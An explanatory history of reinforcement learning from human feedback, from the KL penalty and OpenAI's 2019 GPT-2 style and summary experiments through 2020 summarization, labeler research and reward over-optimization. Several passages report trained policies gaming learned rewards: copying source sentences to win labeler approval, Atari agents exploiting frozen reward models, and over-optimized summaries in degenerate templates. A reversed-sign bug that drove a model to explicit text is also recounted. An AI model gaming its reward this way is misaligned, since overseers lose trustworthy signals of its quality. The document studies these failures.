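The logarithm is zero when both models give the text the same probability, and it grows as the new model's probability rises relative to the original's. Its average over texts generated by the new model is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. The constant β sets the penalty per nat.

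The best possible policy under this rule has a simple form. It multiplies each text's original probability by a factor that grows with the reward:

π_opt(y|x) = ρ(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check that no policy does better, solve this equation for r, which gives r = β log(π_opt / ρ) + β log Z, and put the result into the formula for R. The ρ terms cancel, and the average of R becomes

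β log Z(x) − β KL(π, π_opt)

The first term does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the average is highest when π equals π_opt.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible continuations, a dull one with reward 0 and a cheerful one with reward 2. The original model writes the dull one with probability 0.9 and the cheerful one with probability 0.1. At β = 1, the dull continuation keeps its weight of 0.9, while the cheerful one's weight becomes 0.1 × exp(2), or about 0.74. The cheerful continuation's new probability is 0.74 / 1.64, or about 0.45. Halving β doubles the exponent and raises that probability to about 0.86.

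| β | Probability of the cheerful continuation | Drift in nats | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.10 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.86 | 1.58 | 1.72 |
| Close to 0 | 1.00 | 2.30 | 2.00 |

The first 0.41 nats of KL divergence raise the average reward by 0.70, and the next 1.17 nats raise it by only slightly more than that. As the KL coefficient β approaches zero, the policy comes to write only the continuation with the higher reward, however rare it was before fine-tuning.

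Ziegler and colleagues wanted the penalty to keep the output varied and to keep the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model's scores were valid. In the style tasks, the penalty was also part of the task itself, because labelers judged only mood or vividness and the penalty had to keep the continuation coherent and on topic.

For those tasks the team set a target for the drift instead of fixing β, because two runs with the same β could end up at very different distances from the original model. A small control program raised β, by up to 2 percent at a time, if the drift was above its target and lowered β if the drift was below. The targets were 10 nats for sentiment and 6 for descriptiveness. Spread over 24 tokens, 10 nats is about 0.42 nats per token, which means the new model typically gave each token it wrote about one and a half times the probability that the original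 would have given it.

The idea of the penalty came from outside OpenAI and DeepMind. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), at Google Brain and several universities, trained a network on 30,000 songs to predict the next note of a melody. They then used RL to teach it rules of composition, such as staying in key, while penalizing it for drifting from a frozen copy of the original network. Their objective is the one above, with a constant c in place of β. The share of notes in excessively repeated runs fell from 63 percent to almost zero, and listeners preferred the new melodies. When the researchers trained a network on the rules alone, the original network predicted its notes about as well as it predicted random ones.

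Their second experiment, on strings of characters that encode molecules, exposed a limit of the method. The model could earn a high reward with trivial strings, such as a long chain of carbon atoms, so Jaques and colleagues added hand-written penalties for them. Even then, the trained model favored simple molecules with a lot of carbon, and the average score for resemblance to a drug fell from 0.68 to 0.42. The KL penalty did little to discourage this because it is large only for outputs the original network would rarely produce, and carbon was already very common in that network's output.

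Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) applied the approach to conversation in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*. They studied learning from data collected in advance, because data is expensive to collect and developers have to test a system before it talks to people. Ziegler and colleagues credited both projects for their own penalty.

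### Two styles from 5,000 comparisons

Fine-tuning on 5,000 four-way comparisons worked well for the style tasks. Labelers preferred the fine-tuned model's continuation to the original GPT-2's in 88 percent of cases for sentiment and 86 percent for descriptiveness. In one excerpt, three people walk up to the counter of a police station. The visitors introduce themselves or ask for an officer in the original model's samples, while somebody smiles at them in all three samples from the fine-tuned model.

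Quadrupling the number of comparisons to 20,000 made no clear difference, and neither did collecting them during training. Using human labels instead of the sentiment classifier did. Ziegler and colleagues trained another policy on the classifier, which had learned from Amazon product reviews, this time with the KL penalty. Labelers preferred the policy trained on their own choices 77 percent of the time. Some of the fiction from the classifier-trained policy reads like a customer review. One continuation, of a scene set in a hall with two hearths, begins "I love this. I love this whole room."

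Each of these figures is based on 1,024 excerpts and the majority vote of three labelers from the same workforce whose choices had trained the model. Ziegler and colleagues gave no error bars because they could not estimate how much the results would vary between training runs.

*The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, published in ICLR Blogposts, describes a later reproduction of the style tasks by other researchers. On both tasks, its learning curves nearly matched those of OpenAI's published code, even though part of the original data had been lost. This is good evidence that the training procedure works as described. But OpenAI had released code only for offline training of a much smaller GPT-2, and the reproduction did not cover the summaries, where the serious problems arose.

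### Summaries that copied their sources

At the time, researchers who trained summarizers by RL usually took the reward from ROUGE, a family of measures that count how many words and phrases a summary shares with one written by a person. *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (Böhm, Gao and colleagues, 2019), which appeared in the same month as the GPT-2 paper, compared ROUGE with existing human ratings of 2,500 summaries of news articles. Fewer than half of the summaries that ROUGE picked out as good had good human ratings.

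Böhm and colleagues, who worked in Darmstadt and at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, trained a reward model on those ratings. Its scores correlated with human judgment at about 0.5, compared with less than 0.3 for ROUGE. They then used the reward model to train a program that builds a summary by selecting sentences from the article. Five readers gave its summaries an average score of 2.52 out of 3, compared with 2.27 and 1.66 for two earlier systems. ROUGE ranked the three systems in the opposite order. The test covered only 30 articles, but it supported the same idea as OpenAI's project, that a reward learned from people can be better than a formula.

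Böhm's sentence selector was designed to copy sentences from the source. GPT-2 also learned to copy, although it had no special mechanism for doing so. After Ziegler and colleagues trained it on 60,000 comparisons, 71 percent of the sentences in its Reddit summaries and 98 percent of those in its news summaries came whole from the source. The researchers also checked 30 summaries of each kind themselves, counting a summary as accurate if the source supported everything in it.

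| Model | Sentences copied, Reddit | Sentences copied, news | Accurate, Reddit | Accurate, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | 4% | 8% | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| GPT-2 trained to imitate human summaries | 3% | 16% | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| GPT-2 trained on comparisons | 71% | 98% | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| GPT-2 trained on human summaries, then comparisons | 6% | 30% | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |

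A sentence copied whole usually remains true, but the models that used their own words often swapped names or joined parts of different sentences into a false one. Böhm and colleagues saw the same fault in a program that rephrased sentences. An article reported that the boxer Pacquiao promised to be on time after his opponent, Mayweather, arrived late for a workout, but the summary attributed the promise to Mayweather.

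The model trained on comparisons copied selectively. It began its news summaries with the article's first three words 78 percent of the time, but only 1 percent of the time when the article opened with a label and a colon, as in "Fully charged:". Ziegler and colleagues called such models "smart copiers". They could not show that the reward model was responsible for this selectivity, since the original GPT-2 also skipped these openings.

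Labelers preferred the trained model's summaries to the original GPT-2's in 96 percent of comparisons for Reddit and 91 percent for news. They preferred the model's summaries to the reference summaries written by people 96 percent of the time for Reddit and 84 percent for news.

### Why the researchers distrusted the labelers' verdict

Ziegler and colleagues called it worrisome that labelers preferred the model's summaries to human ones. Copying the first three sentences of the source did even better. For Reddit, labelers preferred those sentences to the trained model's summary in 55 percent of cases and to the human summary in 97 percent. For news, the figures were 60 and 89 percent. When the researchers read the human summaries themselves, they found them accurate and better at conveying the overall message.

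The instructions were part of the reason, because they told labelers to penalize inaccuracy but did not mention copying. The original GPT-2 sometimes copied sentences, and these were accurate, so training reinforced copying. But the human summaries were also accurate, so accuracy alone can't explain why labelers preferred the model's. OpenAI's other explanation was that labelers wanted to work quickly and could do so by choosing whichever summary copied. If so, the reward model learned this shortcut from the labelers, and the final evaluation relied on people who used the same shortcut to judge the results.

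Some of the Reddit reference summaries may have deserved to lose. The posters wrote these summaries themselves, and one printed in the paper reads in full "Emma music gud yes very love magic". A labeler could reasonably prefer a few copied sentences to that, so the 96 percent for Reddit is harder to interpret than the 84 percent for news.

The KL penalty did little to prevent copying, because copied sentences are ordinary English and the original model already produced some. The penalty was also low in these tasks, with β at 0.03 for Reddit and 0.1 for news. At β = 0.03, a summary that was a million times less likely than another under the original model becomes the more likely one under the best policy if its reward is 0.42 higher.

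Agreement rates might show whether the labelers had a standard of their own, but the paper reports them inconsistently. Two people choosing at random among four options would agree 25 percent of the time, and two of the researchers agreed about 60 percent of the time. For a researcher and a labeler, the main text gives 38 percent on sentiment and 46 percent on Reddit summaries. The appendix gives 44 and 38 percent, and lists the main text's figures as the agreement between two labelers, so the main text probably repeats the wrong row.

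If the appendix is right, labelers agreed with one another about Reddit summaries more often than they agreed with the researchers, which would be expected if the labelers shared a shortcut. But the evidence is weak, because the researchers' figure has a margin of error of five points and the summaries in this check came from the original GPT-2, which rarely copied.

Ziegler and colleagues also thought the question was hard to answer consistently. One summary may leave out the main point while another gets a name wrong, and honest people will disagree about which is worse. They suggested asking labelers to describe or correct a summary's problems, because two people may agree that a problem is real even if they disagree about which matters most. OpenAI's next summarization project changed the labeling process extensively.

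### Collecting labels during training

The researchers thought that poor data had limited their results, and that collecting it online had made it worse. The Pong failure of 2017 had given them good reason to try the online method, and they built a system that gathered labels for the summaries throughout training. Halfway through, it had gathered three quarters of the labels it would collect after training began. It retrained the reward model 19 times, each time from the original GPT-2, and paused the policy's training whenever labeling fell behind.

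During online training, a bug in any part of the system broke the whole run, and the researchers often had to switch back to offline training to find it. Scale had to return each label within about 30 minutes, which left little time to check it. By the time Scale identified a poor worker, the reward model might already have learned from that person's choices. Scale tested its workers by mixing in questions with known answers, but these used text from the original GPT-2 and began to look different from the real questions as the policy changed.

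It is uncertain how much the online method improved the summaries. The paper's introduction reports that labelers preferred the online model's Reddit summaries to the offline model's 71 percent of the time, but the table of results gives 64 percent for Reddit and 65 percent for news. In the same table, labelers preferred the Reddit model trained on 30,000 comparisons to the one trained on 60,000 in 60 percent of cases. Ziegler and colleagues attributed such results to noise. The difference between online and offline training could also be partly noise, though the offline model's summaries were also often inaccurate.

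For future work, the researchers proposed batched collection as a compromise. They would collect a large set of labels, train the reward model, train the policy against the fixed reward model, and then collect labels on the new policy's output. Each round could take as long as quality control required.

### The night of the reversed sign

One failure came from a bug rather than from the labelers. While reorganizing the code, someone on the team accidentally reversed the sign of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues noted that this would usually produce incoherent text, presumably because the reward includes the KL penalty, so reversing all of it rewards the policy for drifting from the original model. But the same bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so the two reversals canceled and the penalty still worked as intended. The policy therefore sought the lowest scores while staying close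 to natural English.

In the example with two continuations, this changes the factor exp(r/β) to exp(−r/β). At β = 1, the probability of the cheerful continuation falls from 0.10 to about 0.015. In the real run, the task was to write text with positive sentiment, and labelers had instructions to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative. The model quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text, even when the opening was innocent.

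The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished. They suggested that a version of Toyota's Andon cord, which lets assembly-line workers stop production, would have allowed any labeler to halt the run.

The incident later became well known among people who worry about AI. *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*, a forum post, treats it as the kind of error that could lead a powerful system to cause an outcome worse than extinction. *The true story of how GPT-2 became maximally lewd*, a video script posted by a user called Writer, retells it as the story of a single typo. The incident supports one part of the worry about such errors, because a reward model that can rank outputs from worst to best can guide a policy in either direction, and the KL penalty keeps the bad output as fluent as the good. It gives much less support to the idea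 that such a reversal would go unnoticed, since anyone who read a few samples would have seen it.

### What changed from Atari

The comparisons needed little adaptation. Gwern observes in *GPT-2 Preference Learning* that people can compare sequences of text as well as video. The larger changes were in what the policy had already learned at the start of training, how it received its reward and what its actions could affect.

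The Atari and robot agents of 2017 started with no skill, whereas GPT-2 could already write a plausible paragraph and the labels only had to shift it toward one kind of paragraph. This probably explains much of why 5,000 comparisons were enough to teach it a style. The researchers could also measure how far the fine-tuned model had drifted from the original GPT-2, while a randomly initialized Atari agent has no earlier behavior worth staying close to.

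The 2017 reward model scored every moment of play, but the one for GPT-2 scored each text once, when it was finished. According to ICLR Blogposts, the code takes the score at the last token, after the network has processed both the prompt and the continuation. The score does not show which words contributed to it, so the RL algorithm has to learn this over many attempts. This was manageable because continuations were 24 tokens long and summaries were at most 75.

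GPT-2 also had no environment to act in. In Breakout, the agent moves the paddle and the game determines where the ball goes. When a language model writes a token, it next observes the same text with that token added, as Jaques and colleagues had noted about sequence models in general. Each new prompt came from a fixed collection, regardless of what the model had written before. A bad continuation therefore earned a low score and had no further consequences in training, whereas the grid-world agents had to step into the water to learn to avoid it. The policy had no objects to knock over and no off switch to disable. It could cause harm only by affecting the people who read its output, as it did on the night the sign was reversed.

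## Learning to summarize from human feedback, 2020

In September 2020, a year after the GPT-2 experiments, OpenAI published *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020), its second attempt at teaching a language model to summarize. The researchers kept the basic method but used larger models, trained them differently and worked much more closely with labelers. Six of the nine authors had worked on the GPT-2 project. Christiano led their team, called Reflection, and Elizabeth Barnes, who had run the debate experiments with people, helped hire the labelers.

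The researchers wanted to improve on training models to imitate human summaries. That training does not distinguish serious errors, such as invented facts, from harmless ones, such as unexpected synonyms. It also teaches the model to imitate bad summaries along with good ones.

OpenAI's researchers again used posts from Reddit, about 3 million of which came with a summary by the poster. After removing duplicates and posts from forums that a general reader would not understand, they kept only posts whose summaries had 24 to 48 tokens. This left 123,169 posts, nearly two thirds of them from forums about relationships. They used news articles only as a test, because copying an article's first three sentences is so hard to beat that summarizing news makes a poor training task.

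| | GPT-2 project, 2019 | Summarization project, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of policy | 774 million parameters | 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion |
| Policy's starting point | GPT-2 in the main runs | A model already trained to imitate Reddit summaries |
| Comparisons | Up to 60,000 per task, best of four | 64,832, better of two |
| Collection | Online, during training | In large batches between training runs |
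| Labelers | Freelancers working through Scale AI | About 80 contractors hired through Upwork, Scale and Lionbridge |
| Guidance | Written instructions and about 100 worked examples | Paid training, detailed instructions, a chat room and regular feedback |
| Labeler agrees with researcher | 38% or 46% on Reddit (chance: 25%) | 77% on one subset, 73% overall (chance: 50%) |
| Researcher agrees with researcher | 61% on Reddit (chance: 25%) | 73% on the same subset (chance: 50%) |
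| Value network | Shared with the policy | Separate |

### Changes to the training

The team first trained a model to imitate the Reddit summaries. This supervised model wrote summaries for labelers to compare, and it was the starting point for both the reward model and the policy. The KL penalty now measured how far the policy had diverged from the supervised model.

Starting from a supervised model could not have solved the copying problem by itself. Ziegler and colleagues had tried this in 2019, and the resulting Reddit model rarely copied whole sentences, but 80 percent of the time labelers preferred summaries from the model that did copy. As long as labelers favored copying, further training on their choices would probably have made the model copy again.

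Stiennon and colleagues collected labels in batches, as Ziegler and colleagues had proposed, and retrained the reward model each time on all the labels so far. The first reward model learned from about 10,800 comparisons and the fourth from about 65,000. The team had no systematic plan for which models' summaries to send out for labeling, and thought that others could probably get the same results with a simpler procedure.

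PPO, the RL algorithm, needs an estimate, at each point in a half-written summary, of the score the finished text will get. If the final score is higher than the estimate, training makes the tokens that followed more likely. In 2019 one network both wrote the text and made these estimates, so adjusting it to estimate better could damage its ability to write, especially early in training. In 2020 the team used a separate value network to make the estimates, starting it as a copy of the reward model. The policies reached clearly higher rewards this way, but the second network required more memory.

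### Results on Reddit posts and news articles

Labelers preferred summaries from the 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback over the original posters' own summaries 61 percent of the time. They preferred those from a supervised model ten times as large 43 percent of the time, and those from the 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model about 70 percent of the time.

Some of this gain came from length. Labelers tended to prefer longer summaries, which cover more of the post, and the policies learned to write close to the 48-token limit. To estimate how much this mattered, the researchers fitted a formula to the labelers' choices:

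log-odds that A beats B = a − b + c log(length of A / length of B)

The terms a and b are the quality of the two models that wrote the summaries, and c is how strongly the labelers preferred longer summaries. When the lengths are equal, the last term is zero, leaving only the difference in quality. With this correction, the larger feedback model's figure fell from 70 to 65 percent. Length also explained about a third of its lead over the supervised model of the same size.

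Labelers also rated summaries from 1 to 7 for accuracy, coherence, coverage and overall quality. The larger feedback model beat the supervised one on all four, with the biggest improvement in coverage. Labelers gave a perfect overall score to 45 percent of its summaries, compared with 20 percent of the supervised model's and 23 percent of the posters' own. Copying did not return, as 46 percent of the larger feedback model's text overlapped with the post by a measure based on pairs of adjacent words, compared with 49 percent of the supervised model's.

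The team then gave the Reddit-trained models news articles, without any further training.

| Source of news summary | Average length in characters | Average rating out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 6.7B model trained to imitate Reddit summaries | 127 | 4.41 |
| 6.7B feedback model trained on Reddit | 175 | 5.25 |
| 6.7B model trained to imitate news summaries | 300 | 5.40 |
| Human reference summaries | 314 | 5.54 |
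| T5, a Google model fine-tuned on news summaries | 316 | 5.92 |
| First three sentences of the article | 475 | 6.23 |

The feedback model nearly matched a model of the same size that had been trained on news, though its summaries were little more than half as long. OpenAI also claimed in its announcement that, after adjusting for length, the feedback model's summaries rate above the human references. This claim is less well supported than the raw result because it relies on estimating the quality of the model's summaries at lengths it rarely wrote.

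The high rating for the first three sentences looked like the 2019 problem again, so Stiennon and colleagues read a sample of the labelers' judgments. In 20 of 143 cases, labelers had rated those sentences at least three points above the human summary. Thirteen of those 20 human summaries left out a key point, and ten contained information that was not in the article. The human summaries were "highlights" from news sites, which are often written for readers who have seen the headline. The researchers concluded that the labelers' judgments were reasonable.

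In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues took their labelers' preference for copied sentences over human-written news summaries as a warning about the labelers, but some of the human summaries were bad. The check does not show that the earlier labelers were reliable, because they were a different group with less training, and it applies only to news.

### What the reward model learned

A reward model could predict many of the labelers' choices from surface features such as length. To test whether theirs had learned more than that, the researchers built pairs of summaries for which they knew which one should score higher.

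One test in the paper swapped people's roles in a summary, so that the person who did something became the person it happened to. The altered summary used almost the same words as the original but was no longer true. The 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored the original higher 97 percent of the time, and the smaller one did so 93 percent.

In another test, labelers made small edits to improve existing summaries. One edit changed "pining after a guy" to "pining after my ex", which raised the score by 0.69. Differences in score are predicted log-odds, so the model predicted that people would prefer the new version by odds of about two to one. The model also wrongly lowered the score for some improvements. In a summary about a friend who smashed the writer's phone after seeing a picture of a tarantula, an edit changed the loss of "a good friend" to the loss of "a good phone", and the score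 fell by 0.64.

Overall, the larger reward model scored the edited version higher 83.7 percent of the time, and people who did not know which version was the edit preferred it 85.6 percent of the time. But the results depended heavily on length. When the edit made a summary longer, the model scored the edited version higher 89 percent of the time, about as often as people preferred it. When the edit made the summary shorter, the model scored the edited version higher 66 percent of the time, while people preferred it 76 percent of the time. These figures come from the paper's appendix, and the main text gives slightly different ones.

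Training against this reward model therefore rewarded a policy for length more than the labelers' own preferences warranted. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues tried to prevent this in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) by telling labelers to judge how good a summary was for its length.

Tests with artificial summaries exposed other weaknesses. When one summary was a post's title and the other was the same title repeated twice, the larger model chose the single title only 58 percent of the time, while the smaller model chose it 85 percent of the time. The smaller model did worse when the researchers added "What should I do?" to summaries from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and do not ask for advice. It preferred the version with the question about two thirds of the time, probably because it had learned from the relationship forums that a good summary often ends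 by asking for help. The larger model usually preferred the version without the question.

Across seven reward models of 160 million to 13 billion parameters, doubling the number of comparisons raised the accuracy of the reward model's predictions by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8. On news summaries, the 6.7-billion-parameter model agreed with a labeler 66.5 percent of the time, almost exactly as often as two labelers agreed with each other.

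That is close to the best that could be expected from a model trained on single labels. The limit falls as policies improve, because two summaries from a good policy are harder to tell apart. On pairs written by the larger feedback model, labelers agreed only about 60 percent of the time.

### The cost, and a missing comparison

Training the 6.7-billion-parameter policy with RL took about 320 GPU-days. Collecting the comparisons took a good deal of the researchers' time and thousands of hours of labelers' time, whereas an Atari game in 2017 had needed about five hours of labeling.

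Because of this expense, the results don't show whether the feedback models won because models learn better from comparisons than from examples, or because careful contractors provide better data than Reddit users. The supervised models had learned from Reddit users' own summaries, many of them poor. The feedback models had started from the same summaries and then received thousands of hours of judgments from trained contractors.

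Stiennon and colleagues' results show that human feedback can improve a model well beyond the examples it started from, but not that giving feedback is a better use of a labeler's time than writing good examples. Testing this fairly would have required paying the same contractors to write summaries for an equal number of hours, then training a model to imitate those summaries. The researchers said that this was too expensive.

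A year later, Wu and colleagues ran a test missing from the 2020 paper, of whether comparisons improve a model more than the same number of extra written summaries. The same trained labelers wrote and compared summaries of short passages from books. A model trained on 5,000 written summaries and 5,000 comparisons did about as well as one trained on 10,000 written summaries. A model trained on 10,000 of each did clearly better than one trained on 20,000 written summaries.

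Comparisons also took a third as long to collect as written summaries. At that rate, collecting 10,000 of each takes a third less labeling time than collecting 20,000 written summaries, and at that scale the mix produced a better model, though RL needs extra computing. This is good evidence for a modest version of the claim, that comparisons are worth more than further examples once a model has learned the basics by imitation, but it comes from one kind of task and one size of model.

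### Whose judgment the labels record

In Atari games and simulated robotics tasks, researchers could check a labeler's judgments against the built-in reward. Summaries have no built-in reward, so researchers can only check one person's judgment against another's. This makes the choice of labelers, and what they are told to value, part of the experiment.

Stiennon and colleagues defined the task as writing summaries that were as good as possible "according to our judgments". They hired labelers because they could not compare enough summaries themselves. In their view, a good summary would tell someone who had not read the post what it said.

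New labelers began with a paid trial, during which they saw which summary the researchers preferred in some pairs and why. Those who were too slow or agreed too rarely with the researchers did not continue. Before reading a post, labelers had to write down what each of its two summaries seemed to mean, because an ambiguous sentence is easy to miss once one knows the story. They then read the post and recorded which summary they preferred, and how confidently, on a nine-point scale. They were paid by the hour, not by the pair, which removed one reason to look for shortcuts such as checking for copied sentences.

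The researchers held office hours and video calls to discuss disagreements, and dismissed the weakest labelers. To check whether the labelers' standards were drifting, they had them compare the supervised model's summaries with the posters' own in most batches. The labelers' preference between the two stayed roughly constant.

Labelers agreed with researchers 77 percent of the time, and researchers agreed with one another 73 percent of the time, a difference within the margin of error. These often-quoted rates come from pairs of summaries written by the smaller supervised model, where the researchers had done the most labeling themselves. Over the whole training set, Stiennon and colleagues estimated that labelers agreed with them 73 percent of the time.

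These rates can't be compared directly with those of 2019, because people who guess agree more often when there are only two options. A rough correction is to express agreement as a percentage of the distance from chance to perfect agreement. Corrected agreement between two researchers was 48 percent in 2019 and 46 percent in 2020, so telling good summaries from bad had not become much easier. Between a labeler and a researcher, it rose from between 17 and 28 percent, depending on which of the reported 2019 figures is right, to between 46 and 54 percent. These figures suggest that the labelers had learned to judge summaries much as the researchers did.

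Much of the remaining disagreement looks like random error. Taking the majority vote of three labelers raised agreement with the researchers from 72 to 77 percent. Independent errors would produce a similar gain. If everyone chose the better summary 83 percent of the time, two people would agree 72 percent of the time, and a majority of three would agree with a researcher 78 percent of the time. The team collected only one label for most pairs because it preferred labeling more pairs to getting more reliable labels. Dropping the least confident labels or the least accurate workers did not improve the reward model.

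Researchers can't use agreement rates to detect mistakes that they share with labelers, and training labelers to agree with them makes shared mistakes more likely. Of the 21 labelers who answered the team's voluntary survey, 45 percent were American, 30 percent were Filipino, and most had a university degree. Labelers' backgrounds may not matter much for short summaries of Reddit posts, but Stiennon and colleagues thought they would matter for tasks where people disagree about what a model should do. For those tasks, they wrote, it would probably be wrong to treat researchers' labels as the "gold standard", and developers should hire labelers from the groups that the model affects and involve those groups in defining good behavior.

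OpenAI faced such tasks with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow users' instructions. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) chose about 40 contractors as labelers by testing how well they spotted harmful text and how sensitive they were to the preferences of different groups. They also hired a second group of labelers who took no such test and contributed no training data. The second group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original labelers did, a comparison the 2020 project had not made. Labelers in the second group also agreed with one another slightly more often, 77 percent of the time compared with 73 percent for the original group.

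So the model had not merely learned the quirks of its own labelers, although both groups of labelers came from the same hiring services. Ouyang and colleagues said their model was aligned to the stated preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly their labelers and themselves, and made no claim about human values in general.

### Labels as a research subject, 2025–2026

Several of the 2020 precautions are now standard advice for the method, which became known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists drift in labelers' standards and a bias toward long answers among the common faults of preference data. Its remedies include regular calibration tasks and evaluations that control for length.

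Researchers' views on disagreement among labelers have changed more. The 2020 team treated it mostly as noise that they could reduce by training labelers or average out. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) treats some of it as evidence that several answers are acceptable, and warns that fitting a single reward to everyone's pooled choices hides this. It cites PRISM, a dataset of preferences from 1,500 people in 75 countries, and findings that the mix of labelers changes how the trained model behaves.

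A practical first step is to publish each person's labels, as *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) recommends. It gives the example of HelpSteer2, a dataset that first contained only the average of five people's scores and now includes the individual scores. A developer can use these to train a reward model that predicts a spread of opinions. But even individual labels may not represent a person's settled view. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes audits for judgments that change with the labeler's condition and working circumstances.

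In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) question whether some labels express a preference at all. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people asked about unfamiliar political issues often give an answer, then a different one months later. A labeler choosing between two replies to a question they have never thought about may do the same. Other labelers may have firm preferences but about different things, because one takes "helpful" to mean informative and another comforting. Checking whether each labeler answers consistently would catch the first problem but not the second.

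When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent labelers from existing data on harmful content, the majority verdict changed for 18.6 percent of prompts. This need not conflict with the 2020 finding that removing weak labelers made no difference, because the earlier team was testing how well a reward model predicted choices between summaries. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people often have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. They are more worried about questions of value, which became important when the method moved from summaries to general assistants.

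Developers have also replaced some human labels with labels from language models. In constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model chooses between two replies by consulting a written list of principles, and developers train the reward model on its choices. This avoids labeler fatigue and much of the cost, and anyone can read the principles. But people still have to write them and decide whether the model applies them properly. Ghafouri and colleagues say their doubts also apply to constitutional AI wherever it treats human judgments as the truth.

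OpenAI later extended the 2020 method in two ways. Wu and colleagues used it to summarize whole novels. Their model summarized short passages and then its own summaries, so labelers could judge each step without reading the book. Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT with the same sequence of imitation, comparisons and RL, applying it to the wide range of requests people sent to OpenAI's models.

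## Over-optimizing a learned reward, from Atari to text

A reward model trained on a few thousand human choices makes mistakes, and RL trains the policy toward whatever behavior scores highest, including behavior that scores well only because of those mistakes. If training goes on long enough, the policy's score can keep rising while the quality of its work falls. Researchers call this over-optimization. The 2017 Pong agent that played endless rallies was an early example. Over the next five years, researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI found the same failure in other Atari games, on a robot arm and in written summaries, and then measured how it develops.

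### Frozen reward models in Atari

The two laboratories' next joint project, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), tried to fix two weaknesses of the 2017 method. An agent that starts by moving at random rarely reaches the interesting parts of a hard game, so labelers have little worth comparing. Comparisons also convey only a few hundred bits of information per hour of a person's time. The researchers therefore had an expert game tester record three to nine episodes of each of nine games, and the agent began by imitating them.

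Training then continued much as in 2017, with up to 6,800 comparisons of short clips spread over 50 million steps. An extra term in the training objective pushed the agent to value the expert's moves above the alternatives in the recorded situations. In most experiments, a simulated judge like the one used in 2017 made the comparisons, so the researchers could run many trials and check the learned reward against the true one.

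The combined method beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where points are rare, comparisons without demonstrations produced no progress.

Ibarz and colleagues then took the reward model from the best run on each game, stopped updating it, and trained a new agent from scratch against it. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained alongside a changing reward model, even though having a finished reward model from the first step should have made its task easier. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the predicted reward climbed steeply while the real score collapsed.

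The reward model had worked for the first agent because new labels kept arriving. When that agent began to exploit a mistake, clips of the exploit appeared among those sent for comparison, and the next update to the reward model could correct the mistake. The second agent probably learned differently and found mistakes that no label had covered. Some of these mistakes were in the timing of the reward. The learned reward usually tracked the score closely over spans of 1,000 steps but less closely over spans of 25, and in some games an agent can exploit a reward that comes slightly too early or too late.

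With continuing feedback, agents exploited the reward model only temporarily, mostly when the labels were noisy. Ibarz and colleagues concluded that keeping a person in the training loop was effective at preventing reward hacking in Atari. The experiments with human labelers support this less well. In Pong and Breakout, the labelers cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes get more reward by missing the ball and collecting an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, they penalized dying, which the game does not, and the agent became passive. More labels of the same kind would not have corrected these behaviors, because the reward model had learned the labelers' preferences.

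### "Delusions" on a robot arm

A DeepMind team encountered the problem on a real robot. In *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning*, Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2019) asked people to watch videos of a robot arm and draw a curve showing how close it was to finishing its task. One person could label hundreds of frames a minute this way. The team trained a reward model on the curves and used it to score more than 400 hours of the laboratory's stored recordings. They then trained policies entirely on these recordings before running them on the robot.

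In the early rounds, the policies often exploited what Cabi and colleagues called "delusions", undesired behaviors that the reward model scored highly. An annotator then drew new curves for some of the episodes in which this happened, and the team retrained the reward model and the policy. Two or three rounds were usually enough. On the task of stacking a green block on a red one, the first policy picked up the green block and dropped it, the second attempted the stack, and the third completed it. With familiar blocks, the final policy succeeded in 60 percent of trials.

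The paper describes the delusions in one short paragraph and does not count them. It is good evidence that the failure and its repair both occur outside simulation, but it does not show how common either is.

### Summaries pushed too far

In OpenAI's 2020 summarization project, Stiennon and colleagues tested how far they could optimize a policy against a reward model before the model's scores became useless. They trained a range of policies against an earlier version of their reward model, varying the KL penalty, which discourages drifting from the supervised model. Labelers then compared each policy's summaries with the ones the Reddit posters had written.

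Light optimization against the reward model improved the summaries. As optimization increased, labelers preferred the summaries less than the reward model predicted, and eventually policies with higher scores produced summaries that people liked less.

The paper prints samples from a policy that had drifted 250 nats from the supervised model. OpenAI's final policies drifted 18 nats (the smaller model) and 14 nats (the larger). For a 48-token summary, 250 nats is about 5.2 nats per token, so the policy typically gave each token it wrote about 180 times the probability that the supervised model would.

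One Reddit user complained that their landlord had left a broken fridge unrepaired for a month. The policy's summary begins "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" and ends "please pls halp". Its summaries of posts about gymnastics, debt and a secretive girlfriend follow nearly the same template, with the same misspellings, but still convey the gist of each post.

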